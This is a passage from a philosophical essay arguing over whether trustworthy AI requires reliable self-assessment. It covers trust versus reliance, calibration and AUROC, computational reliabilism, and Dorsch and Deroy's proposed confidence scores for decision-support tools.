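# Reliability about One's Own Reliability as a Requirement for Trustworthy AI

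## What it means to be reliable about one's own reliability

A source of information can be good at getting answers right but bad at knowing which of its answers to doubt. A doctor may diagnose nine patients in ten correctly and have no idea which diagnosis is wrong. Psychologists study this second ability as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers study it through confidence scores and how well those scores match outcomes, and philosophers study it through the theory of trust. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it a practical matter. Steyvers and Peters (2025) observe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that these models increasingly serve as advisers, and that the people they advise need to know when the advice is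 dependable.

People disagree about whether trustworthy AI requires this ability in addition to accuracy. Part of the dispute is about words, because philosophers and engineers mean different things by "trust" and "reliability."

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually start with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They are relying on the poisoner's fear without trusting anyone. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. On this account, trust adds reliance on another person's good will.

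The difference shows when things go wrong, because people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point with an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone.

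Later philosophers have mostly kept the distinction between trust and reliance but disputed the idea that trust depends on good will. People seem able to trust a stranger to behave decently without supposing that the stranger wishes them well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view, which replaces good will with commitment. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else gets into the habit of eating the leftovers. If the leftovers stop, nobody has done anything wrong, but if the two had agreed to eat together and the colleague brings nothing, the colleague owes an apology.

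Many readers of Baier have also dropped the middle term, "let down", and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues against this. A stranger who gives the wrong time and a climbing partner who drops the rope have both breached someone's trust, but betrayal happens only in relationships that depend on loyalty. The paper counts trust in experts among the kinds of trust that need not involve betrayal. Asking a chatbot a question is more like consulting an expert than like being in a relationship based on loyalty. If the paper is right, the relevant question about a machine would be whether it can let its users down, which is a weaker condition than being able to betray them.

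Karen Jones argued in 1996 that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because good will requires a will, which Jones thought firms and governments could have but machines could not. Paul Faulkner allows a thinner kind of trust, predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that the thing will perform. Predictive trust can end in disappointment but not betrayal, and nothing obvious prevents people from having it towards a machine. Here, reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform in a certain way, whatever the cause. Trust means reliance plus a further attitude that makes betrayal, or at least being let down, possible. Whether to act on a chatbot's answer is a question about reliance, and it is no easier for someone who is convinced that machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust.

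Baier remarks that we trust strangers in foreign cities to direct us correctly, "or to tell us so if they do not know". The second expectation depends on self-assessment, and a stranger can meet either expectation while failing the other.

### First-order and second-order reliability

First-order reliability is how often a source gets its answers or tasks right. Second-order reliability is how well it judges and reports where it is likely to be right or wrong. A passer-by who knows half the streets in town, and admits when they don't know one, has modest first-order reliability but excellent second-order reliability. Another may know nearly every street but have poor second-order reliability, because they give directions just as confidently to streets they don't know.

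A source might be good at judging where it is weak but not report it, out of pride or politeness or, in the case of a machine, because of how its developers trained it. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that an AI system acting alone only has to estimate its uncertainty and adjust what it does. A system that advises a person also has to convey that uncertainty, so that the person can focus their checking on the doubtful outputs. A report of doubt is anything a system says, in words or numbers, about how likely its own answer is to be wrong.

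Self-assessment can also be about either one particular answer (case-level) or competence in a whole field (domain-level). Psychologists call these "local" and "global" judgments, and *The future of metacognition research* describes them as a hierarchy in which local judgments affect global ones, and possibly the reverse. For example, a student's confidence in one exam answer affects the mark they expect for the whole paper, which affects how they rate their academic ability.

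People's self-assessments at the two levels do not always agree. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) found that people who got no feedback underestimated their overall performance, although they performed no worse. *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* found that confidence tracked performance most closely when people judged a single answer they had just given, and less closely when they looked back on their performance as a whole. These results come from humans doing laboratory tasks, and machines may well show a different pattern. But the distinction still applies to machines, because domain-level self-assessment helps someone decide whether to ask a source at all, while case-level self-assessment helps them decide which of its answers to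 check.

The levels also call for different tests. Suppose a researcher asks people to rate their memory from 1 to 10 and compares the ratings with their test scores. A large gap could mean that someone rates everything about themselves highly, or that they cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a single overall rating can never separate these explanations. Separating them requires a confidence rating for every answer.

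### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Given such ratings, there are two things to measure. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a source says "75% sure" of a large number of answers, then it is well calibrated at that level when three-quarters of them turn out right. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. (Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters speak of resolution.)

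The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the source got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An adviser can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. One who says "80% sure" of everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case with a constant confidence of 0.6. Servajean and Servajean give the opposite case, someone who assigns 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Here the AUROC is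 1, but the calibration is terrible because the wrong answers are given with near-certainty. AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on the ranking of the confidence scores, not on their absolute values (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Adviser A also shows the difference between the two levels, because it is exactly right about its overall competence in the field but is no help in judging any single answer.

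For someone deciding which answers to check, poor calibration is usually a smaller problem than poor discrimination. A user who works out that "99%" from the second adviser means "wrong" can relabel the scores and use them just as well. Relabelling doesn't help with Adviser A, who gives every answer the same label. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), developers can often repair an AI model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its scores, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. But calibration matters a great deal to anyone facing a single decision. A patient considering an operation needs to know whether the doctor's "fairly sure" means 60% or 95%, and they can't learn that from a ranking of the doctor's past diagnoses. Both calibration and discrimination vary across tasks, domains and models, according to the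 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Three advisers

Now compare Adviser A with two others, each answering 100 questions.

Adviser B gets 80 answers right, the same as A, but flags 25 as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong. Only 5 of the 75 unflagged answers are wrong, so 93% of them are right. The AUROC compares each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. In 1,050 of them (70 × 15), the right answer is unflagged and the wrong one is flagged, and these pairs count fully. In another 500, both answers are flagged or both are unflagged, and these count half. The total is 1,300 out of 1,600, or about 0.81.

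Adviser C gets 90 right and flags nothing.

Suppose that an error nobody catches costs 10, that checking an answer costs 1, and that a check always finds and fixes the error. Someone who uses Adviser B and checks only the flagged answers pays 25 for the checks and 50 for the 5 errors that slip through, 75 in all. Someone who uses Adviser C and checks nothing pays for 10 errors, which comes to 100. Checking everything costs 100 as well. (So, on average, does checking any number of C's answers at random, because each unchecked answer carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, which is exactly the price of a check.)

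| | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Report of doubt | "80% sure" every time | flags 25, of which 15 are wrong | none |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Cost, checking nothing | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Cost, checking flagged answers only | – | 75 | – |
| Cost, checking everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, B is the better adviser to rely on despite being less accurate, but that depends on the loss from an uncaught error. If that loss is L instead of 10, B's total loss is 25 + 5L when the user checks its flagged answers, while C's is 10L with no checking or 100 with every answer checked. B is therefore better only when L is between 5 and 15. Below 5, C's extra accuracy is worth more than B's flags. Above 15, it makes sense to check every answer from either adviser, so the flags no longer matter. If the user can't check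 anything, C is better whatever the value of L. The example shows that good self-assessment can outweigh accuracy, but not that it generally does.

The Brier score is the best-known candidate for a single score covering both qualities, but it also depends on accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Fleming and Lau show how it splits into three parts: the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution. If Adviser C says "90% sure" every time, its score is 0.09 + 0 − 0 = 0.09. If Adviser B attaches perfectly calibrated numbers to its answers, 93% for the unflagged and 40% for the flagged, its score is 0.16 + 0 − 0.053, or about 0.107. C scores better, even though B is cheaper to use at the prices above, because the variance term depends only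 on accuracy and here outweighs the credit B earns for its flags.

Li and Steyvers tested a comparison of this kind on people. They had 110 participants watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which colour was the most common. Participants then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. Those whose assistant was 66% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.50 reached 67%. Those whose assistant was 55% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.99 reached 78%, as high as the group whose assistant had the same AUROC and 66% accuracy.

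The result is good evidence that people can use discrimination when an AI provides it, though the conditions were favorable. The AUROC of 0.99 was close to perfect, whereas Yona and colleagues put the usual range for language models on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust a given level of confidence. Someone asking a chatbot about a rare illness gets no such feedback. Li and Steyvers's mathematical model also has the same limit as the adviser example. When a person's own judgment is no better than chance, they should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

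The two kinds of reliability are distinct but not independent. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone guessing at random on a two-choice test. Half the answers are right by luck, and the guesser has no way to tell which. Skill at the task therefore limits how well someone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean argue that many comparisons of AI systems overlook this, so a gap in AUROC between two models may reflect only a gap in skill at the task. They recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the amount of task information an ideal self-judge would have needed to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing it by d′, the information actually available in the task, gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the available information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating.

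A model's accuracy and its ability to assess its own reliability are only sometimes correlated. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between language models' accuracy and their AUROC, a measure of self-assessment, on one reading-comprehension benchmark. But in *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as models got smaller, while an AUC-based measure of self-assessment stayed level.

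### Three claims that get run together

People who say that AI systems should "know what they don't know" may mean that second-order reliability is a different property from accuracy, that it is part of trustworthiness, or that relying on a source is reasonable only if the source has it.

The example shows that second-order reliability differs from accuracy. Advisers A and B are equally accurate, but only B's reports of doubt help to find the errors. Skill limits how well an adviser can tell its correct answers from its errors, but the two are still distinct, just as height and weight are different measurements even though they are related.

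The claim about trustworthiness is disputed, and weighing practical gains and losses could not settle it, because it concerns what it is to be trustworthy. Its best-known defender in philosophy is Karen Jones, whose account of "rich trustworthiness" includes reliably signalling what one can and cannot be counted on for. Official texts on AI leave the matter open. As *Update Opacity* (2026) explains, "reliability" in these texts commonly means that a system keeps operating correctly under expected conditions, while "trustworthiness" also covers such things as transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. Transparency could be read to include self-assessment, but it need not be. NIST (2021), a document on explainable AI from the US standards agency, comes closer. It proposes a principle of "knowledge limits", under which a system operates only in the conditions it was designed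 for and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. The first requirement is domain-level and the second is case-level. However, NIST offers this as a principle of explainability, so a further argument is needed to make it part of trustworthiness.

An opponent can say that trustworthiness consists of competence and commitment, the two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as clear, and that self-assessment is a further skill that only some jobs require. On this view, a courier who delivers every parcel on time is trustworthy with parcels, whatever they think about their own punctuality.

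The claim about reasonable reliance is also disputed. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that measures of an AI system's discrimination will likely play a critical role as people work out when to take its advice. This is weaker than saying such measures are indispensable, and Adviser C is a problem for that stronger claim. If an uncaught error counts as a loss of 3 instead of 10, accepting all of C's answers gives a total loss of 30, while the best way of using B gives a loss of 40. Relying on C then looks reasonable, although C never expresses doubt. Someone could accept this and still decline to call C trustworthy, so the claim about trustworthiness could be true even if the claim about reliance is false.

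A defender of the stronger claim can reply that relying on C is reasonable only because somebody has counted C's errors and the new questions resemble the old ones. If C were moved to a field where nobody had tested it, the user would have no basis for relying on it. That seems right, but B's flags would also be untested in the new field, and an untested flag might be worth very little. The two sides disagree about how far outside testing alone can justify relying on a system.

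## The view that reliance on tested or self-reported reliability is enough

On this view, people who use an AI system need to know how well it performs, and asking whether it deserves their trust only adds confusion. Some defenders of the view think outside tests are enough to establish this performance, while others also want the system to report how reliable each of its outputs is.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

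Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan divides philosophical accounts of trust into three kinds. On rational accounts, trusting someone means predicting that they will perform, whatever their motive. Affective accounts also require the trusted party to act from good will, and normative accounts add an obligation that the trusted party can be blamed for breaking. An AI system has no feelings and cannot take blame, so it fails the affective and normative conditions. It can meet the rational condition, but Ryan thinks that rational accounts describe only reliance.

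The reason is that people can rely on someone without trusting them, as Baier's poisoner illustrates. In an example that Ryan borrows from the philosopher Potter, women can plan around a sexist employer who treats them well only out of fear of legal sanctions, but they do not trust that employer.

Ryan also worries about responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should answer for it, and saying that the car broke our trust gives the manufacturer an excuse.

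Giving up on trust also has an advantage. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgment about reliability, whereas nobody expects them to agree about whom to trust. If O'Neill is right, public evidence can settle whether to rely on a machine, though we still need to say what that evidence should be.

### Computational reliabilism

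In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that researchers may believe a computer simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers cannot justify the results by going through the reasoning, because a simulation runs through far too many steps for anyone to check. This view, computational reliabilism, applies the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

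Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of linked populations. The third is the history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

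These sources of evidence must also be reliable. A simulation that starts from random data is no use if the random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán and Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), arguing that a system's reliability can give doctors reason to believe its outputs even if nobody can explain them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list three groups of "reliability indicators" for AI: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by the wider community. Their example of scrutiny is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that proposed baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes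 infections in some patients, and the team behind the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. Its users learned about a limit of the system's advice even though its outputs never indicated any uncertainty.

This is the strongest form of the case for outside testing. People rely on thermometers and blood tests that give no indication of their own errors, because somebody has measured them. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability provides "defeasible" reasons to use an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can override. The paper also proposes a new indicator, how well people and the AI perform together.

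Durán and Pozzi themselves point out that when only a few indicators are available, each can have too much influence on the verdict. Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, objects that the theory is circular because it defines reliability as a tendency to make predictions worthy of trust without defining "worthy of trust". Ferrario adds that trustworthiness can change over time. Developers can measure it while designing a system, but it is generally unknown after deployment.

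Durán and Pozzi raise a more relevant problem. Suppose a medical AI usually agrees with human cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the system still counts as reliable because a single error hardly changes its average accuracy, but the patient needed to know whether that one diagnosis was right.

### The reference-class problem

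A track record is an average over some class of cases, and anyone who uses it has to decide which class the present case belongs to. This is called the reference-class problem. Suppose an AI system reads 92% of scans correctly in tests, but 97% for patients under 50 and 75% for scans from an older type of scanner. A new patient is 35 and was scanned on the older machine, a combination the tests didn't include. All three percentages are correct, and the doctor has no obvious way to choose between them.

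Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because narrower classes contain fewer cases. The narrowest possible class contains only this patient, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of computational reliabilism, defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs, not merely a track record. That may be the right definition, but a propensity can also differ from one kind of case to another, and people mostly learn about it from track records.

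The problem affects reliabilism in general, and philosophers call a close relative of it the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that we can describe broadly ("reading scans") or narrowly ("reading blurry scans of young patients"), and the success rate may depend on which description we use. Dutant and Olsson examine James Beebe's statistical solution in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*. Goldman thought this solution was an interesting candidate, but it remains disputed.

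The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models both match a hospital's overall data, but for a group of 1,000 patients, one predicts a 30% chance of relapse and the other predicts 50%. Once the outcomes are known, at least one model must be off by ten percentage points or more for this group, and its developers can correct it. By repeating this, they can bring the models into agreement about most patients. This helps a hospital choose a model, but it does not determine a single correct probability for an individual patient. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* similarly concludes that calibration is always relative to a class of tests.

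A system's own reports of doubt are one way to get narrower reference classes. Testers can measure the success rate of the answers a system flagged, as they can for any other class. Adviser B's flags divided its answers into a large group that was mostly right and a small group that was mostly wrong. Someone who cares only about tested reliability therefore has a good reason to want self-reports, provided that somebody tests those too.

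### Dorsch and Deroy's second score

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) proposes giving users such a self-report. Dorsch and Deroy agree with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, which for them means doing the right thing for the right reasons. But they argue that moral trustworthiness would be unnecessary even if engineers could build it.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. As they describe it, the tool uses hundreds of pieces of data to give each call a score that predicts how likely child-welfare services are to be involved in the long term. If the score reaches a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. The screener therefore needs to follow the score when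 it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy call this "optimal calibration" of reliance, although in the terms used here it depends mainly on discrimination.

A morally sensitive tool would not help the screener do this. Dorsch and Deroy ask us to imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. That person's respect for moral norms would not show the screener which of the person's scores were accurate. Predicting mistreatment takes knowledge of what leads to it, and an amoral expert could have that knowledge. Emotions wouldn't help either. If the screener learned that fear rather than sadness had led to a score of 15 out of 20, they would still have to find out what the fear was about.

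A conscientious colleague might admit that a score was little more than a guess. But Dorsch and Deroy can reply that the admission is what helps the screener, and that a machine does not need a conscience to flag an uncertain score.

Dorsch and Deroy do think moral trust is useful when there is no track record. Someone might let their partner cut their hair for the first time because they know the partner will be careful. The partner's good character makes up for the lack of evidence about their skill. Dorsch and Deroy say this does not apply to the systems they have in mind, because developers train those systems on cases with known answers and can measure how well the systems do.

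What such systems need, on their account, is consistent competence: success at a task in actual situations and also in relevant situations that might have arisen. They mention a study in which users considered a tool unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it again on the same case. To be consistently competent, Dorsch and Deroy argue, an AI system needs six capacities:

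1. It can take its own decisions as input.
2. It can build an internal model of those decisions.
3. It can compare its performance with that model.
4. It can turn the comparison into an evaluation that controls its behaviour.
5. It can take the evaluation as input and use it to update the model.
6. It makes its decisions through this whole process, so that it can remain competent after an error or in different circumstances.

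This resembles what psychologists call procedural metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of one's own information and adjust one's behaviour accordingly. It does not require thinking about one's thoughts as thoughts. A driver does something like this when she slows down in fog because the road is hard to see. Dorsch and Deroy call the machines "quasi-metacognitive" because it is unclear whether current systems do the kind of causal reasoning that genuine cognition involves.

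Dorsch and Deroy propose that the screening tool give two scores, one for the family's risk and one for the reliability of the process that produced the risk score. A screener would treat a risk score of 18 out of 20 differently if the tool's confidence in it were 80% rather than 20%. The tool should also explain its confidence. For example, it might report that its confidence in the 18 depends on a parent's recent drug charges and would drop to 20% without them. In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) later combined reasons, counterfactuals and confidence into a general approach to designing such tools. Dorsch and Deroy also cite experiments in which reliability scores helped people decide when to rely on an AI.

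Dorsch and Deroy reject the goal of trustworthy AI but still require self-assessment, which they count as part of reliability. Computational reliabilists have no such requirement, and they seem to have the better argument on this point. A pocket calculator is consistently competent at arithmetic without monitoring itself. Dorsch and Deroy accept that automated systems without machine learning cannot meet their conditions for reliability, but it is strange to say that a calculator cannot be reliable.

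It isn't clear that their own example meets the conditions either. They report that the screening tool uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Such a model does not take its own decisions as input. Its developers can compare its predictions with what happened and retrain it, but then much of the monitoring happens outside the model. The better argument for a second score is that it would help the screener, though whether it would depends on what the score measures.

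### What the F1 score measures

Dorsch and Deroy say that a reliability score is already available in many systems. Their leading example is the F1 score, which they describe as "also known as 'model confidence'". But F1 measures how well a classifier did on a whole dataset. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds.

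Suppose that a tool classifies calls as high-risk or low-risk. In a test, it correctly marks 40 calls as high-risk (true positives), wrongly marks 10 as high-risk (false positives), and misses 10 that really are high-risk (false negatives). Then:

- Precision = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8
- Recall = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8
- F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

If the tool displays this number as its confidence, the screener will see 0.8 next to every call, whether the call is straightforward or baffling, right or wrong. This makes the tool like Adviser A. The F1 score is a domain-level assessment, but the screener needs a case-level one.

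F1 isn't the probability that a classification is correct, because it ignores true negatives, the low-risk calls that the tool correctly marks as low-risk. If a test has 40 of these among 100 calls and the tool classifies 80% of the calls correctly, F1 is 0.8. If the test instead has 9,940 of these among 10,000 calls, and the results for the other 60 calls are the same, the tool classifies 99.8% of the calls correctly but F1 is still 0.8.

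Dorsch and Deroy also mention that logistic regression and some other methods produce a probability for each class in each case. This is a big improvement, because the probabilities can differ from call to call, and testers can measure their calibration and discrimination. But it leaves two problems.

One problem is that the probability may add no information to the screening score. If the tool gives a family a 90% chance of later involvement with child-welfare services, it is 90% confident in predicting involvement, and if it gives a 50% chance, it has no confidence either way. The confidence follows from the risk estimate, so if the screening score is just that estimate in another form, showing both adds nothing. To add information, a second score would have to measure how firm the estimate is, since a 30% risk based on thousands of similar families is firmer than a 30% risk based on twelve.

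The probabilities also bring back the reference-class problem. Dorsch and Deroy mention "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody battle repeatedly report each other. The tool tends to raise its score with each new allegation, and screeners know about possible motives that the tool has no data on. Suppose the tool is 80% confident in its classification of each of 100 calls and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If 20 of the calls come from custody battles and it gets only 8 of those right, its accuracy is 40% for those calls and 90% for the rest. A screener who recognises a custody battle should ignore the 80%. Per-case probabilities are useful, but they can only reflect the information the system has.

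### Muntean's alternative

Muntean (2019), in *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, comes closer to describing a second score that would give the screener new information. Muntean argues that trusting a machine can be rational if the machine reports its confidence and can correct its own models. It should also track whether its data are noisy and whether its model is a poor fit. Standard neural networks don't do this, but Muntean points to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the output varies a lot between runs, the model is uncertain.

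Muntean contrasts two conditions for rational trust. The simpler one requires only that the machine's chance of being right reach some threshold. The more demanding one requires that taking the machine's confidence into account raise that chance, or at least not lower it.

Adviser B meets the second condition only for some answers. An unflagged answer is 93% likely to be right, up from 80%, but a flagged one is only 40% likely to be right. The average is still 80% (0.75 × 93.3% + 0.25 × 40%), because sorting the answers doesn't correct any of them. The flags help only if someone acts on them. Muntean suggests that the machine itself should act on them, by answering "unable to classify" when its confidence is low.

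The condition is also too easy to meet. Adviser A always says "80% sure", which doesn't change the chance that A is right, so A passes. Muntean would need to require that confidence tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Dorsch and Deroy want machines to have much the same abilities that Muntean wants, but they call the result reliability and Muntean calls it trust. They think people should reserve "trustworthy" for something more than reliability, because the word encourages users to judge machines morally. In one version that Muntean sketches, the machine also assesses the morality of its actions. Dorsch and Deroy's argument about the screener applies to this version, because a moral assessment might be valuable for other reasons but would not show which predictions were accurate.

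### New tasks and general-purpose systems

Dorsch and Deroy set moral trust aside because they say it matters only for new tasks. A critic can reply that every task is new to some extent. The families reported next year will not be the ones in the training data, which may be out of date or include too few families of a certain kind. Many models also work well for some groups and poorly for others. So even when a model has scored well on past cases, its users know less than they should, and this is when Dorsch and Deroy say trust is useful.

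Someone also has to choose which scores to report. In the test with 10,000 calls, a company selling the tool could advertise its 99.8% accuracy and leave out that it missed a fifth of the high-risk calls. Users could trust the people who choose the scores, or rely on regulators and courts to keep them honest. The critic suggests that a machine with some sensitivity to moral norms, if anyone could build one, might also help.

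Dorsch and Deroy have good answers to both points. If the data are out of date, the remedy is to test the system on new data, and a moral sense would not tell the machine that its data were old. People choose the scores, and Ryan's view allows us to trust people. The critic could still say that moral sensitivity might help when testing is incomplete, and even this modest claim casts doubt on the word "unnecessary".

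General-purpose systems such as chatbots are a bigger problem for this view. A language model learns mostly from huge amounts of text, without a set of correct answers for each task that users will give it. A hospital can test a model on one kind of diagnosis, but nobody can test a chatbot on everything people might ask, so benchmark scores give only a rough idea of how it will do on a particular request.

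Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems that developers have trained on data with known answers. They say that using an AI system for a task it lacks the required training for would violate ethical codes and be bad engineering. This is sensible advice for screening calls about child abuse, but it is much harder to follow with a chatbot, whose main attraction is that it can handle requests nobody prepared it for. Users also may not know in advance how much is at stake. Someone who asks for a summary of a letter may not realise that it contains a legal deadline.

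For a request like this, the chatbot has no track record on the task and, if Ryan and Dorsch and Deroy are right, no moral character for the user to rely on instead. The chatbot may still report doubt, but people have tested such reports only on other tasks. The reports would help if a model's ability to recognise its errors carried over to new tasks better than its accuracy does, which is an empirical question that the argument that reliance is enough does not settle.

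## The view that self-assessment is part of trustworthiness

Someone who asks a chatbot to do something nobody has tested it on has to guess whether they can rely on it, just as people often have to guess about each other. The philosopher Karen Jones argues that the most fully trustworthy people spare others this guesswork, because they know what they are good at and make it known. If she is right, and her point also applies to machines, then an AI system that cannot judge its own limits is not fully trustworthy, however accurate it is.

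### Basic and rich trustworthiness

Jones published this account in 2012. In an earlier draft, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones begins by asking why we need the word "trustworthy" when we already have "reliable". For Jones, to count on something is to build an expectation into one's plans that will leave one worse off if it proves false. People count on rivers to stay within their banks, but a river cannot anticipate what people will do, whereas a dog can. People can go further and take into account, when deciding how to act, that somebody is counting on them. Jones thinks we have the concept of trustworthiness because we want to pick out this kind of response and encourage it.

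Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, quote the published definition of basic trustworthiness, which says that B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as "a compelling reason for acting as counted on". A compelling reason can still be outweighed, so a babysitter who leaves early because their own child is in hospital has not shown that they are untrustworthy. B also has to notice that A is counting on them, and roughly for what. People who too readily assume that others are counting on them become meddlesome, while those who are too slow to notice let others down without realising it.

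What Jones calls rich trustworthiness requires self-assessment. B is richly trustworthy with respect to A if B is willing and able to signal reliably to A the domains in which B is competent and would respond to A's dependence, and if there are at least some domains in which B would respond. According to the draft, such signalling takes "competence in assessing my own competence", so that people neither advertise abilities they lack nor hide the ones they have. The words "willing and able" exclude someone who knows their limits but keeps quiet about them. The requirement that there be some domains excludes someone who truthfully announces that nobody should count on them for anything, and a chatbot that attached the same warning to every answer would be close to that.

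Jones writes that "unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us." A village might have two electricians, one careful and one careless, whom nobody can tell apart. In cases like this, according to Alfano and Huijts, people who need help must guess or do without it, and the careful electrician misses out on work and respect. "No use" is an exaggeration, since half the villagers who choose at random will get safe wiring. But they have no way to improve their odds, and listening to the electricians won't help if both sound equally confident.

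According to Jones, people signal what they can be relied on to do mostly by doing it. Saying "trust me" rarely works on anyone who doesn't already trust the speaker. Social expectations also shape what people seem competent to do. Customers expect a pharmacist in a white coat to know about medicines, so a pharmacist who knows nothing about medicines for animals has to say so when asked about a sick dog. A chatbot has a similar problem on a larger scale because it writes fluently about everything, and users may take the fluency as a sign of competence. It therefore has to correct that impression wherever the impression is wrong.

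Jones does not expect people to manage this alone. Friends can help them see their strengths and weaknesses more accurately, and certification boards can improve their self-assessment and do some of the signalling.

### From domains to single answers

This requirement applies mainly to whole domains of competence. An electrician meets it by making clear that they can fix the wiring but not the boiler. Adviser A also meets it by saying "80% sure" of everything. The definition of rich trustworthiness doesn't require flagging particular answers, as Adviser B does, so Jones's account doesn't by itself show that AI systems should flag their doubtful answers.

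One could narrow the domains, from medicine to drug interactions to the interaction between two particular drugs. If the domains keep shrinking until each contains a single question, domain-level self-assessment becomes case-level self-assessment. But competence is a standing ability, and it is hard to say what it would mean to have a standing ability to answer one question once.

It seems better to argue from responsiveness. A patient usually counts on a doctor both to make a diagnosis and to say if it is shaky, much as Baier expects strangers to admit when they don't know the way. A doctor who takes the patient's dependence seriously will therefore speak up about this diagnosis, not just about their general record. Jones comes close to saying this in discussing unwanted trust. Richly trustworthy people who cannot do what someone is counting on them to do will say so and invite that person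 to withdraw their trust. However, this argument depends on responsiveness, the part of the account that is hardest to apply to a machine.

### Hawley on commitments

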